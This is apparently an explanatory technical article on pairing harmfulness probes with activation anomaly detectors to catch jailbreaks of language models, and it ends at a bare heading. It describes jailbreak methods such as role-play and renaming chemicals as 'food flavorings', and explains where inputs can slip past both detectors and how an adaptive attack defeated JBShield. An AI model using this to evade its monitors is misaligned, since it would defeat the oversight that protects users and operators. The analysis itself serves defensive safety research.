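# Inputs that pass both a harmfulness probe and an activation anomaly detector

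## The two detectors and the argument for pairing them

An activation monitor is a safeguard that examines the numbers a language model computes internally while it handles a request. AI companies use these monitors to catch people who try to get dangerous help from a model. The two broad kinds are harmfulness probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled examples of harmful and benign requests, and anomaly detectors, which learn from benign use alone and flag whatever differs from it. The probe is weakest on kinds of harm that nobody has labelled yet, and the anomaly detector is meant to catch those. Running both still leaves a gap, because a single carefully optimized input can sometimes draw a harmful answer from the model without triggering either one.

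### Hidden states and jailbreaks

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state or activation. In LLaMA3 8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries. People can't interpret these numbers by eye, but the numbers have structure. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) describes a progression from local syntax in the early layers to meaning and task in the deeper ones.

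Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets round the refusal, such as by setting up a hypothetical scenario, giving the model a role to play, or telling it to disregard earlier instructions. The obvious defence is a second model that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how attackers got past an earlier system of this sort at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Some had the model swap the names of sensitive chemicals for harmless words, so that reagents became "food flavorings". A classifier that sees only the reply then has little evidence of harm. But the model presumably has to keep track of what the harmless words stand for to give a useful answer. Much of the case for activation monitors depends on this assumption, because if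 it holds, the disguise covers the text but leaves a trace in the hidden states.

A monitor that reads the model's hidden states also adds very little computation, because the model produces those states anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Cunningham and colleagues report that a probe across all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate text monitor, with 4 billion parameters, uses about 8 billion.

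Three AI companies have already used activation monitors outside the laboratory. Google DeepMind drew on the work of Kramár and colleagues to deploy probes for cyber misuse in Gemini. Anthropic ran a probe over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. OpenAI serves two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it.

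### One request, two alarms

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account. The probe's training data probably included many similar requests labeled harmful, and the hidden states for this request will resemble theirs, so the probe should give it a high score. The anomaly detector may well not flag it, because the wording and grammar are ordinary and thousands of innocent people ask how to get back into their own accounts.

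Now the same person writes the request in an invented code and spends two pages explaining the code. The probe's harmful training examples include nothing like this, so the probe may give it a low score. The anomaly detector should be more likely to flag it, because few people write to a chatbot this way.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an unsupervised hidden-state score with LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks. The unsupervised score trailed LLMScan most on plainly stated harmful goals and least on "DAN" prompts, which place the goal in a stock template. LLMScan needed labelled attacks for each model and attack type, while the unsupervised score needed 200 clean examples.

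The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. A common anomaly detector is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state is from the benign average, relative to the spread and correlations of the benign data. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue that anomaly detectors are useful because labels never cover everything. New jailbreaks appear, models misbehave in ways that no labelled set contains, and users bring up subjects that nobody anticipated. A detector that models only safe data isn't limited to particular categories of harm. However, Chen and colleagues also raise an old worry that such methods tend to do badly when each data point has thousands of dimensions.

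### Thresholds, false alarms and recall

Both detectors output a score and flag an input if its score is above a chosen threshold. The hidden states that a detector does not flag make up its acceptance region. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC (or AUC), a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful input above a randomly chosen benign one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

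AUROC can mislead for a monitor in daily use because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would accept. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which a hundred are harmful. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor flags about 50,000 innocent requests, and at most a hundred of its alarms are right. At 0.05%, it flags about 500 innocent requests. Real systems operate near the lower rate. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first version. A flag rate on live traffic is only roughly a false-positive rate, since some of the flagged requests may deserve flagging. Kramár and colleagues likewise chose thresholds with the heaviest penalty on false alarms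 over harmless traffic. Operators need to know the monitor's recall at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful requests it catches while keeping false alarms to a level users will accept.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a monitor with an AUC of .998 may not be identifying malicious content. For example, if the harmful test prompts are all longer than the benign ones, a monitor that detects only length will appear to detect harm.

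### Attackers who know the detector

All these measures are calculated on a fixed set of test inputs. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs inputs to evade it, retrying until one gets through. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic noted that the good results for a set of probes built on Claude 3 Sonnet covered only non-adaptive attacks, because the people whose attacks supplied the test data had no knowledge of or access to the detection methods.

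It is unclear whether probes withstand adaptive attacks better or worse than other classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, claims that an attacker can trick a model's final output but will find its internal representations much harder to manipulate. The blog post on the older probes, however, acknowledges that probes might hold up worse than other classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe sits inside the model under attack.

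Chen and colleagues explain why a good AUROC does not protect against this kind of attacker. AUROC measures how well a score ranks a fixed set of inputs, but the attacker only needs to change one input until its score falls below the threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only to detect new unsafe inputs that nobody designed to evade the detector.

Joint evasion occurs when a single input produces the harmful behaviour while both detectors' scores stay below their thresholds. The attack fails if the input evades both detectors but the model refuses, or if it evades the probe but triggers the anomaly detector.

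### The argument in four steps

Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of a probe and a text classifier and found that the combination let through fewer attacks than either did alone. The probe's and classifier's errors were also more independent than those of two text classifiers. However, both monitors had been trained on data labelled for harm, and nobody expected the pair to catch everything. Pairing a probe with an anomaly detector seems to offer more, because the anomaly detector is meant to flag whatever the labels don't cover.

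1. Whenever a model behaves harmfully, its hidden states differ from those of benign use.
2. Where those hidden states resemble known harm, the probe flags them.
3. Where they resemble neither known harm nor benign use, the anomaly detector flags them.
4. So no harmful input escapes both detectors.

In terms of acceptance regions, the conclusion is that no hidden state behind a harmful answer lies where the two regions overlap.

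The first premise is close to the central hypothesis of Kadali and Papalexakis, that adversarial prompts produce distinct and detectable patterns in hidden states. Their hypothesis concerns the prompts that attackers actually write, but the argument works only if the premise holds for every prompt that anyone could write. A single harmful answer whose hidden states at the monitored layer fell inside the benign range would refute it. For some requests, the harm also depends on who is asking. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cyber requests look very much like common and valuable defensive ones. A security tester and an attacker can send the same sentence to the same model, which produces identical hidden states for both.

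The second premise fails if the probe has learned from its training examples to detect something narrower than harm. If those examples were all short, the probe may give a low score to a harmful request in the middle of a long document, even though any human reader would recognise it at once. The word "resemble" is also imprecise, because a hidden state can be close to those of known harmful inputs in nearly every respect and still differ in the one weighted sum that the probe computes.

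The third may fail in a similar way. The anomaly detector reduces thousands of numbers to a single score, which may not match what a person would call unfamiliar. A new and harmful request could be strange in a few directions but ordinary in all the others, so its overall distance would be moderate. If the detector often flags innocent but unusual requests, the operator also has a reason to loosen the threshold, which enlarges the acceptance region.

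The conclusion follows only if the premises hold without exception. A recall figure can support at most "usually flags them", and with that weaker wording the conclusion becomes "few harmful inputs escape both". That may be good enough against people who do not know about the detectors, but an adaptive attacker will look for the exceptions. The most likely place to look is between the second and third premises, where a hidden state resembles known harm too weakly for the probe to flag it and benign use too closely for the anomaly detector to flag it.

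### Results on inputs not aimed at the detectors

Chen and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of detector. They ran six open models and recorded one hidden state per exchange, at the last token of the model's reply, so the detectors' input reflected the answer as well as the question. The benign data, about 206,000 examples per model, covered mathematics, coding, general instructions, and the harmless parts of the safety benchmarks. It included the models' correct refusals of attack prompts, so a failed attack could count as safe. The harmful data, about 314,000 examples per model, covered requests for harmful content, toxic language, and jailbreaks from eight attack methods that targeted the models and not the detectors.

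In the table, recall is the figure at a 5% false-positive rate, and every value is an average over the three categories of harm.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Recall, probe | Recall, probe on raw hidden states | Recall, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.892 | 0.964 | 0.928 | 0.458 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.905 | 0.748 | 0.409 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.957 | 0.905 | 0.458 |
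| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.843 | 0.948 | 0.910 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 0.751 | 0.641 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.756 | 0.876 | 0.688 | 0.264 |

By AUROC, the linear probe looks very good (0.972 to 0.993) and Mahalanobis distance looks fairly good (0.756 to 0.914). Mahalanobis distance looks much weaker by recall. It catches between 26% and 64% of the harmful inputs, missing more than half on five of the six models, while the probe catches between 88% and 96%. The two measures also rank the models differently, since Mahalanobis distance has a higher AUROC on LLaMA3 than on Gemma but much higher recall on Gemma.

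Part of the probe's lead over Mahalanobis distance comes from its input. Chen and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance on the raw hidden states, but they gave the probe the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. A linear probe on the raw hidden states has an AUROC of 0.959 to 0.988 and a recall of 0.688 to 0.928. Using the raw states cuts the probe's lead in recall on Gemma from 30 points to 11, though the probe stays ahead on every model.

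The probe also had labels for the harmful data, so we can learn little from the test about harm that the labels leave out, which is what the anomaly detector is meant to catch. Chen and colleagues treat the probe as an upper bound, not a competing method. Other anomaly detection methods can do better than Mahalanobis distance, but the best of the study's seven unsupervised methods on each model reaches a recall of only 0.359 to 0.725, well short of the probe. The 5% false alarm rate is also generous, at fifty times the rate Cunningham and colleagues used to set their thresholds. At a stricter setting, the recall of either detector can only stay the same or fall.

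Anomaly detectors do flag unusual but innocent requests in practice. Chen and colleagues tested FreqMask-KM, one of their own anomaly detectors, on two benign datasets absent from its training data. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar benign text, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar text, depending on the model. An adjustment that used labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the unfamiliar benign data reduced this to 4.1% or less, but the adjusted detector needs examples of harm, which the original did not. Chen and colleagues warn that loosening the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more harm through, and they recommend using anomaly detection to complement supervised safeguards, not replace them.

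The benefit of adding a second detector depends on how many of the harmful inputs it catches are ones the first misses, which cannot be determined from their separate recall figures. On LLaMA3, the probe misses about 95 of every 1,000 harmful inputs, and Mahalanobis distance catches about 409 of the 1,000. If the probe also catches all 409, the second detector adds false alarms without catching any more harmful inputs. If the 409 include most of the 95 that the probe misses, few harmful inputs pass both detectors.

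## What each detector accepts

Two detectors with the same recall can miss quite different inputs, because the hidden states that each leaves unflagged form regions of different shapes, determined by the formula for its score. In the formulas below, x is a hidden state, d is its number of entries, and τ is the threshold.

### The probe's half-space

One way to build a probe is to average the hidden states of the benign training examples (call the result μ₀), average those of the harmful examples (μ₁), and check which average a new state lies closer to. The score is the difference between the two squared distances:

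‖x − μ₀‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀) · x + ‖μ₀‖² − ‖μ₁‖²

The term ‖x‖² appears in both distances and cancels. The last two terms are the same for every input, so they only move the threshold. This leaves the dot product w · x, with w = μ₁ − μ₀, which is the difference-of-means probe. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) compute w at each layer from the hidden states at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts. They call it the refusal direction, after work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction of this kind controls refusal in 13 open chat models.

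Logistic regression finds its weights by another route. It turns the weighted sum into a probability of harm, p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and training adjusts w and the constant b to make the average loss small. The loss is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a benign one. A harmful example costs 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, but 2.30 if the probability is 0.1, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights. If the operator flags every input with p above some cutoff t, the rule is the same as

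w · x > log(t / (1 − t)) − b

Changing t slides the boundary without turning or bending it.

Both probes accept any state x with w · x ≤ τ. These states form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The half-space has no outer limit, so a state on the benign side passes however far it is from the training data. Changing x at right angles to w doesn't change the score. In LLaMA3 8B, where x has 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe measures x along only one direction.

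### The Mahalanobis ellipsoid

The Mahalanobis detector's score is

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where μ is the benign mean and Σ is the benign covariance, a d-by-d table recording how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, converts raw differences into units of the benign data's own spread.

If two entries each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both about 2.8 from the mean by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9, because benign data often has both entries high and very rarely has one high and the other low. A detector that checked each entry separately would give the two points the same score.

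The anomaly detector accepts states inside an ellipsoid centred on the benign mean. The ellipsoid is long in directions where benign states vary a lot and thin where they hardly vary. The detector flags any state far enough from the mean, whatever the direction. If benign states follow a Gaussian distribution, the ellipsoid's surface has constant probability density, which is why people also call this a density detector.

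If benign chatbot inputs on different topics, such as coding, recipes and homework, form separate clouds of hidden states, a single ellipsoid large enough to hold them all also holds the empty space between them. A hidden state in that space would pass even though it resembled no benign input. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) fits a separate Gaussian to each benign dataset and uses the distance to the nearest one, so the accepted region is a union of smaller ellipsoids.

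That method also fits Gaussians to malicious datasets and subtracts the distance to the nearest of those. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar while the model writes its answer, with one benign and one malicious Gaussian at each monitored layer. These scores need labelled harmful examples, so they belong with the probes. The boundary is curved when the two Gaussians have different covariances. If they share a covariance Σ, the squared terms in x cancel, as they did for the difference of means, leaving a linear probe with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Logistic regression approaches the same weights under those conditions. These weights put less emphasis than the plain difference of means on directions in which benign states vary a lot.

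### Why the covariance needs shrinkage

Nobody knows the true Σ, so the detector has to use an estimate from N benign examples:

S = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum of (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ over all the examples

For LLaMA3 8B, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If N is no larger than d, the sample doesn't vary in some directions, so S has no inverse and the formula for D can't be used.

A larger sample removes that obstacle, but the estimated variances can still be far off. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and N is twice d. By chance, S will have a variance of only about 0.09 in some direction and about 2.9 in another. Inverting S gives the first direction a weight of almost 12 instead of 1, so ordinary variation along it looks anomalous. This was less of a concern for Chen and colleagues, who fitted their detectors to about 165,000 examples per model.

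Shrinkage corrects the estimate by pulling it towards something simpler. For datasets with few samples, the contrastive-scoring paper uses the Ledoit–Wolf version:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ) S + λ (tr S / d) I

Here tr S / d is the average variance per entry, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method computes from the data. The method moves every variance part of the way towards the average. With λ = 0.1 and an average variance of 1, a direction with an estimated variance of 0.001 ends up at about 0.101, and its weight in the inverse falls from 1,000 to about 10. Liu et al. and Chen et al. use a simpler version, S + λI, which adds the same amount to the variance in every direction.

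The inverse of the covariance matrix can be unstable even in low dimension if data are scarce. Derya and Sunar score only 15 features per prompt, but they still need Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to get a stable inverse. They calibrate on few prompts, and the features are strongly correlated because they measure the same kind of thing at different layers.

Shrinkage makes the acceptance region wider than the true benign spread justifies in directions where benign states hardly vary. For example, if the true benign variance along a direction is 0.01, an input that differs from the mean by 0.5 is five standard deviations away and should add 25 to the squared distance. After shrinkage with λ = 0.1, the variance becomes 0.109 and the same difference adds only 2.3.

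### What an autoencoder rebuilds

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Trained only on benign hidden states, it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score:

score(x) = (1 / d) × the sum of (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² over the d entries

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The acceptance region is whatever the network rebuilds with a small enough error, which need not be anywhere near the benign data.

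*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) first proves that principal component analysis (PCA), the simplest relative of the autoencoder, can perfectly reconstruct points arbitrarily far from every benign example. PCA finds the k directions in which the data vary most, stores a point's position along them, and discards the rest. If the columns of a matrix V are these directions, PCA reconstructs a centred point x as VVᵀx. A point that already lies in the flat k-dimensional space spanned by these directions loses nothing, so its reconstruction error is zero. We can therefore project a benign point onto this space and move it within the space, as far as we like from all the benign points, without increasing the error. The acceptance region is a slab of limited thickness around the flat space, and it extends forever.

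A trained autoencoder with only linear layers learns the same flat space, so the proof also applies to it. For networks with nonlinear layers, Bouman and Heskes give a small example. Suppose every benign point lies on a diagonal line, at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. A network that compresses each point to one number learns to store its position along the line. It then rebuilds (1000, 1000) exactly, with an error of 0, but turns (2, 1) into (1.5, 1.5), with an error of 0.25. The distant point therefore gets a lower anomaly score than the point close to the benign data.

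Bouman and Heskes also found low reconstruction errors far from the benign data, and in the gaps between benign clusters, with more complicated synthetic datasets and with real images. Some earlier researchers had tried to prevent this by also checking distances or densities within the compressed space. That works for PCA, because limiting the distance along the flat space makes the accepted region bounded. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that it does not always help with nonlinear networks. None of these experiments used a language model's hidden states, and whether any prompt could push a hidden state that far from the benign data is a separate question.

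### A shift of four standard deviations

Although the ellipsoid is bounded, it can still contain a lot of space in high dimension, so being bounded doesn't by itself make it the safest of the three shapes.

Suppose benign hidden states have 1,000 independent Gaussian entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1. (Assuming independence loses little generality, because rescaling by the covariance turns any Gaussian distribution into this one without changing the Mahalanobis distances.) Harmful states have the same spread, but their mean is 4 units away in the direction the probe measures. Each detector's threshold flags 1% of benign states.

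With w scaled to length 1, the probe's score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for benign states and on 4 for harmful ones. The threshold is 2.33 because 1% of benign states score above it. A harmful state goes undetected if its score is more than 1.67 below the harmful average, which happens about 5% of the time, so the probe's recall is about 95%.

The Mahalanobis detector adds up the squares of all 1,000 entries. For benign states each square averages 1, so the total averages 1,000. The total follows a chi-squared distribution with 1,000 degrees of freedom, whose standard deviation is √2,000, or about 45. The threshold is 1,107, which 1% of benign states exceed. Harmful states differ only along the shifted direction, where the average square is 4² + 1 = 17 instead of 1. Their total therefore averages 1,016, which is still about two standard deviations below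 the threshold. The detector catches only about 2.5% of harmful states, compared with the 1% it would catch by flagging inputs at random at the same rate.

The same shift moves the probe's score by four standard deviations and the Mahalanobis score by about a third of one. The hidden state contains the information, but the random variation of 999 irrelevant directions makes it hard to detect in the Mahalanobis sum. The Mahalanobis detector would catch half of the harmful states only if the shift were about 10.4, because the square of the shift has to make up the gap of 107 between the benign average and the threshold.

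With fewer dimensions, there is less variation to obscure a shift. The table repeats the calculation for other values of d, using a 1% false-positive rate and assuming that the detector scores the shifted direction. For 15 dimensions, Palomar College's *Critical Values for Chi-Square (Table)* gives the threshold as 30.578.

| Dimensions | Threshold on squared distance | Recall for a shift of 4 | Shift needed for 50% recall |
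|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30.6 | 48% | 4.1 |
| 22 | 40.3 | 38% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 135.8 | 11% | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,107 | 2.5% | 10.4 |
| 4,096 | 4,309 | 1.6% | 14.6 |

The probe's recall would be 95% in every row. The shift the Mahalanobis detector needs grows roughly with the fourth root of the dimension, so going from 1,000 entries to about 4,000 raises it by a factor of about 1.4.

When the shift runs along w, the probe catches harmful states that the anomaly detector misses. But a kind of harm missing from the labelled data might produce a shift of the same size at right angles to w, which the probe ignores. The probe's scores for harmful states then have the same distribution as its scores for benign ones, so it flags only 1% of them. The Mahalanobis detector is equally sensitive to shifts in all directions, so it still flags 2.5%. Together, the two detectors catch at most 3.5% of the harmful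 states in the situation the anomaly detector was meant to handle.

This weakens the third premise of the argument for pairing, that the anomaly detector flags states which resemble neither known harm nor benign use. No attacker is involved and nobody has tried to hide the shift. The premise could still hold if these states count as resembling benign use because their total distance is ordinary, but then neither the second nor the third premise covers them, and the argument gives no reason to expect either detector to flag them.

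Real harmful inputs seem to be easier to detect than the ones in this example. The Mahalanobis detector would have an AUROC of only 0.60 here, well below what Chen and colleagues measured on any of their six models. The harmful states in their data presumably differ from benign ones by more than a single shift of this size. If the harmful states in the example also had 10% more variance than benign ones in every direction, the detector's recall would jump to about 57%. Mahalanobis distance adds up small differences across all thousand directions, so it detects a change spread thinly over many of them much better than one concentrated in a few.

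### Local sparsity

The obvious remedy is to score fewer dimensions, but it is hard to choose them without examples of harm. Chen and colleagues rely on a property they call local sparsity.

This approach starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a hidden state is a sum of a few concept directions from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder is trained to recover that set, here as 16,384 features. It computes feature values z = ReLU(Wx + b) from the hidden state x, where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and then reconstructs x from z. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the feature values, which drives most of them to zero. For some of the models, a typical input activates only about 100 features.

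Local sparsity is the claim that similar benign inputs share most of their active features. Having few active features per input isn't enough to lower the dimension, because different inputs could use entirely different ones. But if local sparsity holds, a benign input and all the benign inputs near it together use far fewer than 16,384 features. For example, coding questions might use one small set of features and cooking questions another. A detector could then compare a coding question with other coding questions using only the features relevant to code.

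Chen and colleagues grouped the benign data into clusters and counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance. Within a cluster, using the features most often active there, the median count was 22 for LLaMA3, 20 for Qwen3 and 17.5 for GPT-oss. Across all the benign data and all the features, the counts were 72, 43 and 78. Even these counts are small, but that doesn't help a Mahalanobis detector much, because it rescales every direction to the same variance, so a direction with almost none of the variation has as much weight as the one with the most.

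FreqMask-KM, the simpler of their two detectors, works as follows.

1. Compute the sparse autoencoder's features for every benign training example.
2. Group the examples into between 50 and 200 clusters, depending on the model, and record the centre of each.
3. Find the features that are active most often across the whole benign set, and ignore all the others when scoring.
4. For a new input, find the nearest cluster centre and add up the absolute differences from it over the features kept in step 3.
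5. Flag the input if the total is above the threshold.

In feature space, the acceptance region consists of diamond-shaped regions, one around each centre, and it places almost no limit on the features that step 3 dropped. This is a little worrying because a feature that responds mainly to a new kind of harm would rarely be active in benign data, so step 3 would probably drop it. The detector would then have to rely on the harm's effects on more common features.

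The second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which features to use for each cluster, along with small adjustments to the sparse autoencoder. Its score is the reconstruction error. At a 5% false-positive rate, it had higher recall than Mahalanobis distance on all six models, by margins ranging from 0.001 on Gemma (0.642 against 0.641) to about 0.30 on GPT-oss (0.719 against 0.421).

It's less clear that locality produced the gain. Chen and colleagues also tried a version of FreqMask-KM that picks the most active features separately in each cluster, which should fit the theory better than a single selection for all clusters. Its average AUROC on the five larger models was 0.790, compared with 0.904 for the single selection and 0.893 for plain Mahalanobis distance. Ignoring the less active features made a large difference only on GPT-oss and Gemma, where it added 0.119 and 0.090 to the AUROC.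 On the other four models the change was 0.014 or less in either direction.

Chen and colleagues also analyze the detector theoretically, treating the sparse autoencoder as given and comparing the detector fitted to n benign examples with the ideal one that unlimited benign data would produce. Under their assumptions, the number of examples needed to identify the right features grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, which helps explain why the task is feasible with 16,384 features. The error from having a limited sample shrinks roughly as √(Ks/n), where K is the number of clusters and s is the largest number of kept features that vary within any one cluster. Clustering errors add to this. But the theorem is about learning the shape of benign data, and Chen and colleagues state that local sparsity alone is not enough to determine whether harmful inputs fall outside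 that shape.

In their measurements on LLaMA3, a single threshold that flagged 5% of benign inputs overall was too loose for many clusters. It was above every benign score in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten benign examples, so a harmful input assigned to one of those 71 could score higher than every benign input there and still pass. In another seven, it flagged more than half of the benign inputs. The adjustment that reduced FreqMask-KM's false alarms corrects for this by rescaling the scores within each cluster. It also has to be able to reverse a cluster's scores, because all six models had clusters in which harmful inputs tended to lie closer to the centre than benign ones.

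## How two alarms combine, and when the second one helps

An operator who runs both a probe and an anomaly detector has to decide what happens when only one of them fires. The most cautious rule flags an input if either fires, so an input passes only if its hidden state lies in both acceptance regions. The opposite rule flags an input only if both fire, so lying in one of the two regions is enough to pass. The operator can also merge the two scores into one and set a threshold on that.

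Suppose each detector catches 90% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones, and their errors are independent. If the system flags an input when either detector fires, it catches 99% of harmful inputs and wrongly flags 1.99% of benign ones. If both must fire, it catches 81% and wrongly flags 0.01%. The argument for pairing a probe with an anomaly detector depends on using the first rule.

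### When both must fire

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) flags a prompt as a jailbreak only when two alarms both fire. It scores each prompt for a "toxic concept", which separates harmful prompts from benign ones, and for a "jailbreak concept", which separates jailbreaks from plainly worded harmful prompts. To get the toxic score, the detector subtracts the average benign hidden state from the prompt's hidden state and measures how closely the difference lines up with a direction learned from labelled examples. It computes the jailbreak score the same way, but subtracts the average harmful hidden state and uses a separate direction and layer. Both scores depend on labels, so neither is an anomaly detector, but requiring both alarms to fire works the same way for any two alarms.

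The detector requires both scores to be high because Zhang and colleagues found that models represent the harm in a jailbreak much as they do in a plain harmful request, but that the jailbreak also adds something that makes the model more likely to comply. A plain harmful request should therefore raise only the toxic score, and the model will usually refuse it anyway. With 30 jailbreak prompts for calibration, the detector averaged 0.95 accuracy across nine kinds of attack and five open models.

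The toxic threshold is the one that maximizes recall minus the false-positive rate on the calibration data, so it gives equal weight to a percentage point of each. With a hundred harmful requests in a million, as in the earlier example, a percentage point of recall is one harmful request, while a percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 innocent ones. Requiring a second alarm removes some of those false positives, so the both-fire rule appeals to anyone who sets thresholds this way.

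It also means that an attacker only has to evade one alarm. Derya and Sunar tested this on LLaMA3 8B, where the detector's developers had reported that no adaptive attack succeeded. Across five settings, an average of 46.2% of the inputs they generated escaped the detector and drew an unsafe answer, with 53.4% doing so in the best setting for the attacker. The jailbreak score was above its threshold for every generated input, so the inputs that escaped did so because their toxic score had dropped below its threshold. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples didn't fix the problem, so an unlucky choice of threshold can't explain it.

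With the same thresholds, an either-fires rule would have flagged all of these inputs, but that doesn't settle which rule is better. Zhang and colleagues set the jailbreak threshold using only jailbreaks and harmful prompts, so nothing in the calibration limits how often benign prompts exceed it. An attacker facing the either-fires rule would also try to lower both scores. This may be harder, since Derya and Sunar noticed that when one score fell, the other tended to rise.

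JBShield's second component acts on each alarm separately. It adjusts the model's hidden states one way if the toxic score is high and another way if the jailbreak score is high. The highest attack success rate against this component was 30.7%, which is some evidence that fewer attacks succeed when a system responds to either alarm instead of requiring both.

A cascade can apply the both-fire rule implicitly. To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues screen all traffic with a lightweight classifier and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one, which makes the decision. An exchange is blocked only if both stages flag it, so a harmful exchange that the first stage misses gets through. The remedy is a very loose threshold on the first stage. In a version with two text classifiers, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic, far too much to refuse outright.

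The loose threshold seems to have worked. Human testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to that cascade, compared with two in 226,000 for an earlier system with a single large classifier. Both rates are about 0.009 per thousand queries, though seven vulnerabilities are too few for a precise comparison. The testers also needed less time on average to find those in the cascade. The later production system uses a probe in the first stage and averages the scores of the probe and a text classifier in the second. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

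A rule that flags an input only when both the probe and the anomaly detector fire can't catch more harmful inputs than the weaker of the two catches alone. On LLaMA3 8B, Mahalanobis distance caught only 41% of harmful inputs at a 5% false-positive rate, so the combined rule would miss at least 59% at that threshold.

### Sharing a false-alarm budget

If an input is flagged whenever either alarm fires, two alarms that each flag 1% of benign inputs together flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. An operator who can tolerate only 1% in total must tighten both thresholds, so that each alarm flags about 0.5% if the split is even.

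In the earlier 1,000-dimension example, splitting the budget evenly lowers recall on known harm from 95%, with the probe alone, to about 92%. It raises recall on harm the labels left out, which lies at right angles to the probe's direction, from 1% to about 1.9%. The even split therefore catches more harm overall only if more than about three-quarters of harmful inputs are of the left-out kind. If the probe instead gets 0.9% and the anomaly detector 0.1%, recall on known harm stays near 95%, but recall on the left-out kind rises only to about 1.2%.

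The anomaly detector in that example is very weak, and a better one would more easily justify its share of the allowed false positives. For any pair, though, a fair test sets the probe alone to the pair's total false-positive rate and then compares recall. People often report that a pair catches more than the probe alone without mentioning that it also raises more false alarms. Loosening the probe's threshold until it raised as many false alarms might have caught just as much.

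### Merging the scores

Merging the two scores can catch inputs that fall just below both thresholds. Suppose we rescale the scores so that each detector's threshold is 1. An input that scores 0.9 on both passes a rule that flags an input when either detector fires, but a rule that flags totals above 1.5 catches it. This helps because an adaptive attacker is likely to look for such inputs. However, the summed rule misses an input that scores 1.2 on the probe and 0.1 on the anomaly detector, which the probe alone would have flagged.

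The usual way to choose the weights is to fit them to labelled examples, as in a small logistic regression with the two scores as inputs. This suits two monitors that look for the same labelled harm, like the probe and text classifier that Cunningham and colleagues averaged. For a probe and an anomaly detector, it may defeat the purpose of adding the detector. The probe's score already contains most of the useful information about labelled harm, so the fit will probably put little weight on the anomaly score. In the 1,000-dimension example the best weight is exactly zero, because the ratio of the harmful density to the benign density at any point depends only on the probe's score. The operator also can't learn from labelled examples how much weight unlabelled harm deserves.

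Correlated errors also matter when choosing which detectors to combine. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) looks at groups of language models that judge whether statements are true or false. The models' errors are strongly correlated, so picking the most accurate models doesn't always give the best group, as it would if the errors were independent. In one example, a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% gets the right answer, while a group averaging 81% gets it wrong because nearly all the GPT models in it share an error pattern. An anomaly detector with mediocre recall could likewise be a useful addition to a probe.

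### The formula for shared misses

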